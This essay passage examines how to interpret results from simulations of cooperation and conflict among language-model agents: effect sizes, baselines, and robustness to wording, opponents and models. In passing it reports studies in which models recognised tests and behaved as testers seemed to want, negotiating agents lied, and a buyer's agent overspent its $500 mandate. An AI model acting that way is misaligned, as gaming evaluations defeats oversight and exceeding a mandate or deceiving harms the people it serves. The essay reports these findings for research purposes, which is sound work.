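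To make the seed, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation based on 10,000 simulated games. They kept only examples that defended cooperation whatever the other team had done, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B on them. They tested the seed in three scenarios it hadn't seen (a trade war, a contest for computer chips and a version with no story), with ten runs per condition. With five seeds in the team, cooperation reached 95.6%.

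In the main experiments, the other team always defects. With each extra cooperative round, the seed's team therefore scores 3 points less and the other team 9 points more, before the multipliers. If the cooperative rounds were spread evenly over the multipliers, the rise to 62.2% lowered the seed's team's score by about 28 points per game and raised the other team's by about 84. The joint score improved, but the seed's team was exploited more often.

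The seed has a vote too, so it can raise the team's cooperation rate without persuading anyone. If the untrained agents vote independently, a team rate of 24.8% means that each votes Black about 36% of the time. Replacing one with an agent that always votes Black would then raise the team's rate to about 45%. This estimate is rough because real teammates talk before they vote, but it suggests that the voting rule could account for a good part of the gain.

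To isolate persuasion, the researchers ran a test in which seeds could announce their vote but not argue for it. They report that cooperation was only 38% with one muted seed and 50% with three. The second figure is odd, because three seeds that vote Black are a majority of five and should produce 100%. These percentages may average over both teams, since 100% for one team and 0% for the other makes 50%. The joint score of 0 with three muted seeds fits this explanation, because a score of 0 against a team that always defects is possible only if the seeds' team cooperated in every round. If so, one muted seed brought its own team to about 76%, more than the 62% with arguments, and the test would provide no evidence that persuasion mattered.

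The votes are better evidence. After hearing a single seed, untrained agents switched from Red to Black 61 times and from Black to Red 28 times. With four seeds, the counts were 37 and 0. A team with four seeds has only one untrained agent left to persuade, so switches to Black rose from about 15 to 37 per untrained agent even though the total fell. Some agents would probably also switch after a discussion without a seed, so the net shift of 33 votes toward Black with one seed isn't all due to the seed.

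A control seed trained on general reasoning problems raised cooperation to 41%, so the gain over this control is 21 percentage points rather than 37. Part of the control's gain may be chance, because five control seeds produced only 31%. The large gap between 31% and 95.6% is good evidence that the content of the training mattered.

The researchers also replaced the seed with models that lacked its training. Kimi-K2, which had helped to train the seed, produced less cooperation than the seed did, even when prompted to value everyone's welfare equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the seed with an ordinary prompt but better with the equal-welfare prompt. The abstract mentions only the comparison in which the seed did better. Hsing and colleagues argue that a prompted proprietary model isn't a practical seed for open systems, but the result still means that a good prompt can match or beat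 the training.

The effect also differed greatly between scenarios, which the average doesn't show. In a separate test with five runs per condition, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip scenario but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war. A reader who expects a gain of 37 points in a new dispute could be far off in either direction.

#### The second simulation

Sugarscape puts 100 agents on a grid where they need both sugar and spice to survive, so they have to trade. Hsing and colleagues compared a population of trained agents with one of untrained agents, and told the agents in both to exploit others. In the trained population, trades succeeded in 91.5% of encounters, and 85% of agents died of old age instead of starvation. In the untrained population, the figures were 21.6% and 13%.

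The abstract attributes the 91.5% to "a seed", right after the result for one seed among four teammates. But here all 100 agents in one population were trained and none in the other were, so the fourfold difference measures how trained agents treat each other and doesn't show that they influence untrained ones. The comparison also seems to use only one population of each kind.

Another test did measure the influence of trained agents on untrained ones. The researchers mixed trained agents with altruistic prompts into a neutral population and counted only trades between untrained agents. These trades succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents, and 34.5%, 30.2% and 38.2% of the time when trained agents made up 20%, 40% and 50% of the population. Hsing and colleagues emphasise the later part of the simulation, where the rate rose from 9.7% with 20% trained agents to 55.3% with 50%. That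 is almost a sixfold rise, but 9.7% is the lowest of the four values. The rate with no trained agents was 17.9%, and the rise from there to 55.3% is about threefold.

### Small denominators and ceilings

A rise from 5% to 10% is a 100% improvement, and so is a rise from 40% to 80%, but the first is much easier to get by luck. If only 1 of 20 baseline runs ends in a deal, a single extra deal doubles the rate.

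The seed study probably contains such a case. The three scenarios together started at 24.8%. If the trade war and the chip scenario started at 32% and 38%, as in the five-run test, the version without a story must have started at about 4% and risen to about 71%, a 16-fold increase. This reconstruction combines two sets of runs, so the true starting rate could easily be 2% or 9%, which would make the increase 35-fold or eightfold. A researcher who averaged the relative gains of the three scenarios would report a rise of about 540% instead of 151%, mostly because of this one uncertain starting rate.

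Hsing and colleagues chose Qwen3-14B because it had done worst of seven models in a preliminary comparison. They regard this as a stringent test of their method. But a low starting score also leaves more room for improvement and makes the same absolute gain a larger percentage.

At the other end of the scale, a baseline of 90% leaves at most 10 percentage points to gain, or 11% in relative terms. An intervention can therefore look weak only because the agents already cooperated. The seed study shows how much this matters when comparing models:

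| Untrained teammates | No seed | One seed | Difference | Relative rise | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.8% | 62.2% | 37 points | 151% | 50% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65% | 92% | 27 points | 42% | 77% |

Qwen responded more than LLaMA by the first two measures of change, but LLaMA responded more by the third, which equals the relative fall in defection.

None of these measures is sure to carry over from one model to another. Multiplying LLaMA's 65% by Qwen's factor of 2.5 gives 163%, and adding 37 points gives 102%, both impossible. Halving LLaMA's defection gives about 82%, and multiplying its odds of cooperation by five gives 90%, which is close to the actual 92%. Applying an odds ratio never gives a rate above 100%, but the result can still be wrong. For a third model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the same calculation gives a rise from 41% to 78%, but the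 actual average was 66%.

The share of the gap closed also assumes that 100% is the goal, which it isn't against a partner that always defects.

### Scores without a natural zero

An escalation score that drops from 6 to 3 has fallen by 50%. If the researchers had added 10 to every score, the same change would be from 16 to 13, a fall of 19%, even though nothing in the simulated conflict would be different. Percentages make sense for quantities such as fish, dollars or months of survival, where zero means none, but the zero point of a weighted escalation score depends on the weights the researchers chose.

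Rivera and colleagues, for example, subtract 4 points from every weight. Without that subtraction, a nation that takes three actions a day would score 12 points more each day, and the 50% fall from 6 to 3 would become a 17% fall from 18 to 15. Elbaum and Panter's 57% reduction also depends on where their scale puts zero. That reduction supports the claim that escalation fell, but not that the crisis became 57% less dangerous.

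Scores that can be negative cause even more trouble. A rise from −10 to 20 works out as a change of −300%, which looks like a large drop. In Hsing and colleagues' game, the joint score ranges from −150 to 150. In their preliminary comparison, Kimi-K2 averaged 127.2 and Qwen3-14B 25.2, so Kimi-K2 seems five times as good. When selecting training examples, the researchers converted the joint score to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the two models would score 0.92 and 0.58, and Kimi-K2 would seem only 1.6 times as good. The gap is 34% of the full range on either scale, so the share of the range is safer to report than a ratio.

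### Cohen's d and agents that barely vary

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It doesn't depend on where the scale's zero point is, because adding 10 to every score changes neither the difference nor the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that the average person who received the intervention scored higher than about 79% of those who didn't.

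People differ a lot, but copies of one language model with the same prompt may barely differ at all, especially at a low temperature. Dividing by such a small standard deviation makes d very large. Suppose an intervention raises the cooperation rate from 0.40 to 0.95. If the standard deviation is 0.25, d is 2.2. If it is 0.08, d is about 7 for the same rise in cooperation. Once d exceeds 3 or so, the two sets of runs hardly overlap, and a larger value mostly means that the runs within each set were more alike.

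The same change in behaviour can give a small or a very large effect size, d, depending on whether researchers count each choice or each run of the game as an observation, and on how many rounds a run has. Suppose cooperation rises from 40% to 60% and the choices are independent. The standard deviation of a single choice is 49 percentage points, so d is 0.4. For cooperation rates over runs of ten rounds, the standard deviation is 15.5 points and d is 1.3. With 100 rounds per run, d is 4.1.

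If the agents don't vary at all, d is undefined because the standard deviation is zero. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo never defected in the first round of any of the 20 runs per condition, even when the researchers swapped the payoffs so that a lone defector got the long prison sentence and a lone cooperator went free.

#### An effect size above 7

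*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes building four principles from Buddhist traditions into AI systems: mindfulness (awareness of one's own reasoning), emptiness (holding beliefs and goals loosely), non-duality (drawing no sharp line between oneself and others) and boundless care. The paper's third version reports that prompts based on these principles improved results on the AILuminate safety test (d = 0.96) and raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (d > 7).

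A d of 7 could be a rise of 70 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10, or a rise of 14 points with a standard deviation of 2, so it doesn't show that the prompts did seven times as much for cooperation as for safety. The two values of d aren't comparable if the standard deviation in the safety test includes differences between many kinds of request, while the one in the game includes only repeated plays against the same partner. To judge the size of the change from the effect above 7, readers also need the raw cooperation rates, the opponents, the number of runs and their spread.

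Shimo, in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, a blog post, describes an informal replication. Three models played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies, with and without a prompt containing the four principles. There was only one trial per model:

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% | 99.2% | 1.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 61.7% | 70.0% | 0.18 |
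| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 87.5% | 0.32 |

These values are much smaller than 7, but the first comes from a rise of almost 47 points, nearly the largest possible. A single trial has no spread between runs, so Shimo approximated the standard deviation from the cooperation rates, as if each choice were a separate coin toss. A standard deviation calculated this way is typically much larger than the standard deviation between run averages. The replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original effect size.

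Shimo's code repository, *Contemplative Agent Rules*, contains a second test that follows what Shimo calls the original protocol. Games last ten rounds, and the opponents cooperate with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had a d of 0.18 in the blog post, had values of 12.73, 9.90 and 3.00 in this test, with two runs per condition. The raw rates were also very different from those in the blog post, so the change of formula doesn't fully explain the difference.

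The d of 12.73 is for a rise from 5% to 95%. Two ten-round runs average 5% if the agent cooperated in no rounds of one and one round of the other, and 95% if it cooperated in nine rounds of one and all ten of the other. Each pair has a standard deviation of 7.07 percentage points, and 90/7.07 is 12.73. If the agent had cooperated in two rounds of the second baseline run instead of one, d would have been 7.6. A d above 7 can therefore come from as few as four runs, though Laukkonen and colleagues may have arrived at their figure another way.

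Shimo concludes that smarter models resist ethical prompts. But the two models with smaller gains started higher, so a ceiling could produce the same pattern. Shimo checks this by calculating each gain as a share of the largest gain possible. The share was 98% for Qwen 2.5, 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for Qwen 3.5, so a ceiling alone can't explain the differences. Still, the comparison covers only three models, with one trial each and no measure of how smart they are, so it can't establish a trend. Shimo acknowledges that the sample is too small for claims of statistical significance.

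### Which figures to report

Readers can't work out the level of cooperation in each condition from a relative improvement or from d, so a report should give those levels and the difference between them, with its confidence interval. Researchers who also report d should state the standard deviation they divided by and whether it describes variation across choices, runs or scenarios.

Shimo's figures for Qwen 2.5 show why a report also needs separate results for each scenario and opponent:

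| Opponent | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 100% |
| Always-cooperate | 100% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Always-defect | 5% | 95% |
| Tit-for-tat that defects in round 1 | 5% | 100% |
| Random | 5% | 100% |

The average rise from 52.5% to 99.2% doesn't describe any of these games. The prompt would have had no effect on cooperation with only the first three opponents, and would have raised it about 20-fold with only the last three. The extra cooperation also lowered the model's total score over all six opponents from 285 to 271 points. Against always-defect, the model lost 96 to 1, the same score as in the invented example in the section on scores.

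A relative figure is the right one when the effect is roughly proportional to the starting level. Suppose a new rule stops half of all accidental escalations before they lead to war. It cuts the share of runs that end in war from 40% to 20% in a tense scenario and from 4% to 2% in a calmer one. The relative reduction is 50% in both, so it is the best basis for predicting the effect in a third scenario where 10% of runs end in war. Researchers should first check that the relative reduction is similar across scenarios. Relative figures are also useful for comparing amounts in different units, such as tons of fish and dollars of profit, provided that zero means "none" in both.

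Whether such a rule is worth adopting depends on the absolute difference. The rule prevents one war in every five runs of the tense scenario, but only one in every 50 runs of the calm scenario. If it has a drawback, such as slower responses to real attacks, it could be worth adopting in the tense scenario but not in the calm one.

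## Whether the gain survives a change of model, prompt or opponent

In a robustness test, researchers change one feature of a study that shouldn't matter and see whether the result holds. They have to rerun both the baseline and the intervention after each change, because the gain is the difference between the two. Suppose an intervention raises cooperation from 30% to 50%. If the rates are 60% and 80% after the researchers reword the game, the gain is still 20 percentage points. If both rates are 50%, the gain has disappeared, even though the treated agents cooperate as much as before.

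A gain may be smaller with a new model, prompt or opponent just by chance. If two gains each have a standard error of 6 percentage points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 8.5 (6 × √2). Gains of 20 and 8 points are then compatible with the same true effect, although only the 20-point gain is statistically significant.

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, since a gain that depends on one phrasing isn't worth testing on five expensive models.

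### Reworded prompts

Researchers can test the effect of wording without writing new code. They write several versions of the intervention and of the game description, keeping the meaning the same. If the gain appears with only one version, it came from the phrasing rather than the underlying idea.

The experiment by Ye and colleagues with differently formatted personas also covered three other models and two other kinds of rewording. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

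| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Varying only the record of past rounds would have made these simulations look stable. The effect of a rewording also depends on the opponent. The persona format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. Two copies probably amplify the effect because each responds to the other's defections. For DeepSeek, however, the effect was 9 points smaller between copies, so researchers should test rewordings in the same kind of match as their main result.

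Rewording a prompt can change how much agents cooperate, even when the new wording is logically equivalent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity scores of the kind described in the section on baselines. The agents cooperated less when the researchers gave the same information as a difference (for example, 20% different instead of 80% similar).

### Other temperatures

Changing the temperature alone can create or erase a large gain. Suppose a prompt raises a model's probability of choosing "cooperate" from 48% to 52% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the same prompt raises it from 31% to 69%, and near 0, from almost 0% to almost 100%. If a large gain at low temperature nearly vanishes at temperature 1, the intervention has only slightly shifted a nearly even choice.

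A low temperature also doesn't make an agent's strategy predictable. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) ran 250 prisoner's dilemma games of up to 50 rounds, pairing the model Mixtral 8x7B at temperature 0.1 with opponents that defected at random with a set probability. Even with identical prompts and opponents that never defected, Mixtral defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others. One unlikely early move can cause this difference, because the model reads the record of past moves before choosing its next one. All the games used the same temperature, so they don't show how much of the variation a lower one would remove.

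The main experiment in that study tested steering, which means adding a pattern associated with some concept to a model's internal activity while it runs. Chojnacki calculated how likely LLaMA3-8B was to defect in round 4 after each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds. The abstract reports that steering with a "good-faith negotiation" pattern lowered defection by 28 percentage points, but this compares steering towards good faith (47%) with steering away from it (75%). The unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so steering towards good faith lowered defection by about 23 points from the baseline.

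The prompt called cooperation "green" and defection "blue", and steering with patterns for these two words also had a large effect. The good-faith pattern might therefore make the model favour the word "green", whichever action it stands for. Repeating the test with the colours swapped would show whether it does.

### Renamed games and changed payoffs

Renaming the moves or changing the story around them leaves the incentives unchanged. If the gain disappears after such a change, the intervention changed how agents respond to certain words rather than how they handle a conflict of interest. Changing the story can itself affect cooperation as much as many published interventions do. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business setting with one about sharing among friends, across three models and four games. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher in the friendly setting,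 although this estimate is based on reconstructed published rates rather than new runs.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection of stories. A language model wrote its 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, each based on one of six simple games. Fifteen models then recommended a move for each side. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, they recommended cooperation to both sides 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the outcome was mutual defection about 91% of the time.

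Adding the payoffs as numbers while keeping the story had a smaller effect. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game in which two sides head for a collision and each hopes the other will swerve), the best joint outcome became 10.6 percentage points less common. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, while results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. Repeating the same prompts five times changed the overall results by only 1.6 points, so more runs wouldn't have revealed this sensitivity to how the game is presented.

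Researchers can also change the payoffs without changing the incentives. In one test for *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, each player received 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other cooperated. A player gets this bonus whatever it does, so the gain from defecting stays the same. Another test replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes. The overall pattern held with the ranking, but cooperation was much lower at the similarity scores where the models switch from defecting to cooperating. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate measured with a single payoff table may not be a stable property of the model.

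The gain should disappear in some games, such as Deadlock, where both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. If an intervention still raises "cooperation" there, it has taught the agents to pick a certain move even when it harms both sides.

### Exploitative and unfamiliar opponents

Testing with new opponents requires writing or finding them, and an intervention can fail the test in two ways. If the gain appears only with friendly partners, the intervention won't help in a real conflict. If the agent cooperates more with everyone, including those that take advantage of it, the intervention has made it easy to exploit.

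An extortionist is a demanding opponent for this test because it cooperates just often enough to keep the other player cooperating while earning more than that player. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired models with either a scripted extortionist or a scripted generous opponent, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The researchers also varied what they told the models about the opponent's reputation and which facial expressions they showed them after each round. Over 20 rounds, three recent models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionists. An intervention that raised cooperation only with extortionists would probably make these models worse negotiators.

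Scripted opponents don't adapt, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A tougher test is to instruct another language model to earn as much as possible from the treated agent, over enough games to find its weaknesses.

Cooperation that looks stable among copies of one model may not last once other models join. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of two copies of one, the pairs reached the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put GPT-4o and o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, into groups of four for a ten-round public goods game, with 100 runs for each mix. Groups of GPT-4o alone kept cooperating at a very high level. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started with a cooperation rate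 of 95% and o1 with 20%, and the group's rate ended below 50%.

### Longer and open-ended play

Longer games cost more because each run needs more calls to the model. If the gain fades after a few rounds, the intervention only made the agents' opening moves more cooperative. If the gain disappears when the agents know which round is last, it depended on their expecting to deal with each other again.

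Recent models behave very differently from each other when they know which round is the last. Against generous opponents, de Melo and colleagues found that Claude 4.6 always cooperated in round 20 and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and expressions. The last round accounts for only 5% of a 20-round average, so the average hides this difference. In a negotiation, however, the last move may determine whether a party keeps its promise.

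The chance of another round should matter too, but Tewolde and colleagues found that varying it had little effect on cooperation in repeated games. The models may respond to repetition without accounting for the value of future rounds. A gain from repetition could therefore persist even when the expected number of future rounds is too small to justify it.

In Payne's nuclear crisis tournament, GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline, so a researcher who had run only open-ended games would have judged it restrained. Of the tournament's 21 games, nine were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. On a scale where 125 means nuclear signalling, 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The published percentages imply that it used tactical weapons in one of six appearances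 in open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline.

The deadline may not explain all of this. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the disputes differed too, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. The opponents also differed. GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four open-ended games against other models, but Gemini in five of its eight games with a deadline. Against Claude alone, it went from 0–3 without a deadline to 3–0 with one, but that is only six games. Simulated accidents also raised the peak to 1,000 in two of the eight deadline games. Payne argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which supports the deadline explanation. Running each crisis with and without a deadline would test that explanation directly. Chupilkin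 made this kind of comparison by changing only what the agents knew about the length of the game.

### Other models

Testing other models means repeating the whole study for each one. If the gain appears in only one model, it supports a claim about that model but not about language-model agents in general.

Li and Shirado compared models from four developers with their reasoning counterparts. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated this many times in 100 trials:

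| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the drop ranged from 3 to 93 points. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated, so its reasoning counterpart could not cooperate much less. The Claude pair is the best comparison because the researchers used the same model and only switched reasoning on, and its drop was small. The other pairs also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain their gaps.

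Li and Shirado also tested the effect of longer reasoning within a single model. GPT-4o's cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps before choosing. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example they give, the last of five steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may come from such wording rather than from longer reasoning.

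An effect can also disappear from one generation of models to the next. De Melo and colleagues pooled results from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with earlier human data and found 11 percentage points more cooperation with opponents whose faces showed cooperative emotions than with those whose faces showed competitive ones. In the three newer models, emotion had no significant overall effect, though strategy and reputation still did. The smaller sample (10 runs per condition instead of 39) doesn't explain this, because 180 runs for each type of expression would easily have revealed an 11-point effect. A change in procedure might explain it, since the newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones didn't in the main runs. The researchers note that asking for explanations can change behaviour.

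Researchers sometimes explain away a model that doesn't fit their theory. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), teams of agents played prisoner's dilemma tournaments, with five repetitions per condition. Two models, Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperated most when repeated play was combined with rivalry between teams. A third, Cogito, cooperated more under rivalry alone, and Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well. That may be right, but researchers need to test understanding separately, preferably before they see which models fit the theory.

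### A different simulation

The most laborious test is to build a second simulation with its own rules and scoring. If the gain doesn't carry over, it may have depended on a quirk of the original game. Hsing and colleagues did this when they moved from team votes to trading in Sugarscape, although they tested a somewhat different claim there.

Comparing published studies takes less work than running new tests, but the same name can refer to different interventions. In Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval*, contracts raised cooperation most, followed by mediation. When Cobben and colleagues tested five arrangements on six models, a mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points and contracts by only 3. But they added a text describing each arrangement to the scenario, while the agents in *CoopEval* drafted their own arrangements and voted on them. Contracts in *CoopEval*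 could also change payoffs, which makes them more like the "contracts with penalties" that Cobben and colleagues tested separately.

The same study shows more clearly that an intervention can fail in a new game. In Chicken, neither side swerved in 6% of games without either intervention, 38% with contracts and 26% with messages between the players. An average over all six games would have hidden these increases. Models often went straight when they learned that the other side would swerve, which is the best reply in Chicken but disastrous if both sides do it.

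### Models that know the literature

Language models learn from decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent may repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to the situation. An intervention could raise cooperation just by leading the model to draw on that literature, and such a gain might not extend to a dispute that no textbook covers.

The usual precaution is to remove familiar words. Tonini and Galke called the moves "action a" and "action b", much as Affonso used meaningless letters. Li and Shirado worried that models might have read that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games, so they wrote only that "future interactions are uncertain", without saying that the game would repeat. These measures make it harder for a model to recognize the game but don't prevent it from doing so. Tonini and Galke's prompt still listed payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are the standard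 numbers for a prisoner's dilemma.

A stronger check is to keep the appearance of the familiar game but change which move is best. De Melo and colleagues did this with a harmony game, in which cooperating always earns a player more, whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and some of their explanations show them defecting to match the opponent, as one might in a prisoner's dilemma. The newer models cooperated every time, even with opponents they had punished in the prisoner's dilemma. This is good evidence that the newer models respond to the payoffs, though the researchers call it a first signal. A model could also have read about the harmony game. To test a claimed gain, the most useful comparison is between the familiar game and an altered one. If the intervention works only in the familiar game, recall is a likely explanation.

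### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave as the testers appear to want. This could distort the gain as well as the level of cooperation, because a de-escalation prompt makes the purpose of the test more obvious than a neutral prompt does.

Cobben and colleagues used another language model as a judge to read the written reasoning of ten models and look for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The judge found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. This check covers only what a model writes down, and de Melo and colleagues caution that a model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its decision. The judge may also miss cases, so researchers should mix in transcripts that clearly contain such recognition and count how many it flags. If it flagged only a quarter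 of them, a measured rate of 0.34% would imply a true rate of about 1.4%. Researchers should also report the rate separately for the baseline and the intervention.

Researchers can also vary the clues that a scenario is a test, running it once with a note that it is an exercise and once with realistic details such as names, dates and earlier correspondence. If the gain is much larger with the note, the agents are probably behaving as they think the testers want. If the gain is the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents may have assumed that both versions were tests.

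Recognising a test could also make agents less cooperative. The models in *GT-HarmBench* cooperated less when shown numerical payoffs. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the numbers trigger more self-interested reasoning, but the models might also have recognised an exercise in game theory and given the textbook solution.

### When one model and one setting are enough

Someone who runs one model in one negotiation system could argue that most of these tests are unnecessary, because the intervention only has to work there. That is a good reason to discount a failed test on another model or in another simulation. It also fits with *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, in which Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure robustness separately for each claim and each model. They ask for modest tests when a simulation only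 suggests ideas, stronger ones when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is meant to guide a policy or intervention.

The reply doesn't excuse a failure on wording or opponents. The operator of a system controls its model, prompt and temperature, but not how users describe their disputes, which agents the other side sends or how long the talks last. For a claim about one system, sufficient evidence would be:

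- runs with the exact model version, full prompt and settings of the deployed system
- scenarios drawn from the disputes it will handle, in the words of real users
- the opponents it is likely to meet, and at least one that tries to exploit it
- a confidence interval that excludes gains too small to be worth having
- a repeat of the test whenever the model or prompt changes

A report based on this evidence should name the model and setting in its main claim. A claim such as "This prompt raised agreement in our refund disputes with this model" is useful and can be supported without testing 15 models.

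Such a result can go out of date in less than a year. Google and xAI announced Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Cobben and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, but the providers withdrew both models before the researchers could rerun them for the revised 2026 paper. Nobody can now check those two results on the same models. Operators of deployed systems face the same problem when a provider retires the model they use, so they should keep their scenarios, prompts and scoring code ready to test a replacement.

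## From simulated conflict to real negotiation

A gain that holds up with new wordings, opponents and models could still disappear among people negotiating a lease or a ceasefire, because simulations leave out much of what makes such talks difficult. In Chupilkin's game, agents can only attack or do nothing. He lists features a fuller version could add, including unequal information, shifting power, alliances and leaders who answer to a public at home. Real negotiators also have something to lose and a history with the other side, can leave the talks, and have to carry out any agreement they reach.

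### What simulations leave out

A missing feature can make a measured gain too large or too small, depending on how the intervention works.

A language model loses nothing when its simulated nation loses a city, so a prompt that asks for concessions will probably get more of them from agents than from people who have to live with the result. The lack of real losses may also make agents more hostile than real leaders at baseline, which would leave too much room for improvement and inflate the gain. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, cite early attempts by the US military to replace human wargame players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play but also to more use of nuclear weapons. By contrast, simulations will understate the effect of an intervention that works through fear, such as a vivid description of the losses a war would cause, because agents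 have nothing to fear.

Most negotiators act for someone else. A union official needs the members' votes, and a diplomat needs a government that can survive the deal. Simulated agents usually sign on their own authority, so an intervention that makes them more conciliatory looks better than it would if they had to persuade a suspicious constituency. An intervention that helps negotiators defend a deal to their own side would look useless in the same simulation. Agents that have a mandate may not keep to it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900.

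Some simulations include private information, such as the price limits in *Used Car Salesbots?*, but in many, all agents see the same payoff table. An appeal to fairness can then work well because both sides can check what is fair. In a real negotiation where each side can hide its limits, the same appeal might be a bluff, so the simulation probably overestimates the gain. It probably underestimates the gain from a mediator who helps the parties learn each other's needs, since the simulated agents already know them.

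Each run starts afresh, so the runs are independent, but the agents have no history of lying to each other. People in a long dispute may see a trap in a friendly gesture that agents take at face value, so a simulation without a history probably exaggerates the benefit of such gestures. A simulation that stops after one deal also misses the damage that lies can do to later dealings, so it overrates interventions that encourage deception and underrates those that make agents honest. In *PieArena*, the benchmark built on business-school cases, GPT-5.2 had a lie rate of about 34% and Gemini 3 Pro had one of about 40%.

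A player in a matrix game can defect but usually can't leave. In a real negotiation, a party should walk away from any offer worse than its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is the outcome it can get without a deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, explains that warmth helps keep the other side at the table, but may matter less if that side has very poor alternatives. If so, a simulation without an exit underestimates the benefit of a friendlier tone and overestimates the benefit of hard bargaining, because it leaves out the risk that the other side will walk away.

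*PieArena*'s negotiators bargain over a short, fixed list of terms, such as salary, start date and location. In real negotiations, people can break a deadlock by adding a new term. A couple who won't lower the price of their house might offer to leave the furniture. A fixed list makes interventions that encourage such offers look weaker than they are. It may also make other interventions look more reliable than they are, because a party can't derail the talks with a new demand on the last day.

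Simulated negotiations usually end when the parties agree, so they don't test whether the agreement lasts. Suppose a prompt raises the agreement rate from 50% to 70%. If 80% of the original agreements last but only half of the additional ones do, the share of disputes with a lasting agreement rises from 40% to 50%, a gain of 10 points rather than 20. The disputants in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* showed signs of what sociologists call surface-level consensus, or outward agreement without real acceptance. Agreement rates can also understate an intervention's benefit. A mediator who insists on settling inspections and payment dates may get fewer agreements before time runs out, but more that last.

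### Experts and models in the same crisis

Researchers can measure part of this gap by putting people and language models in the same simulation. Lamparth and colleagues did so with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each writing the discussion and decisions of a whole team of six.

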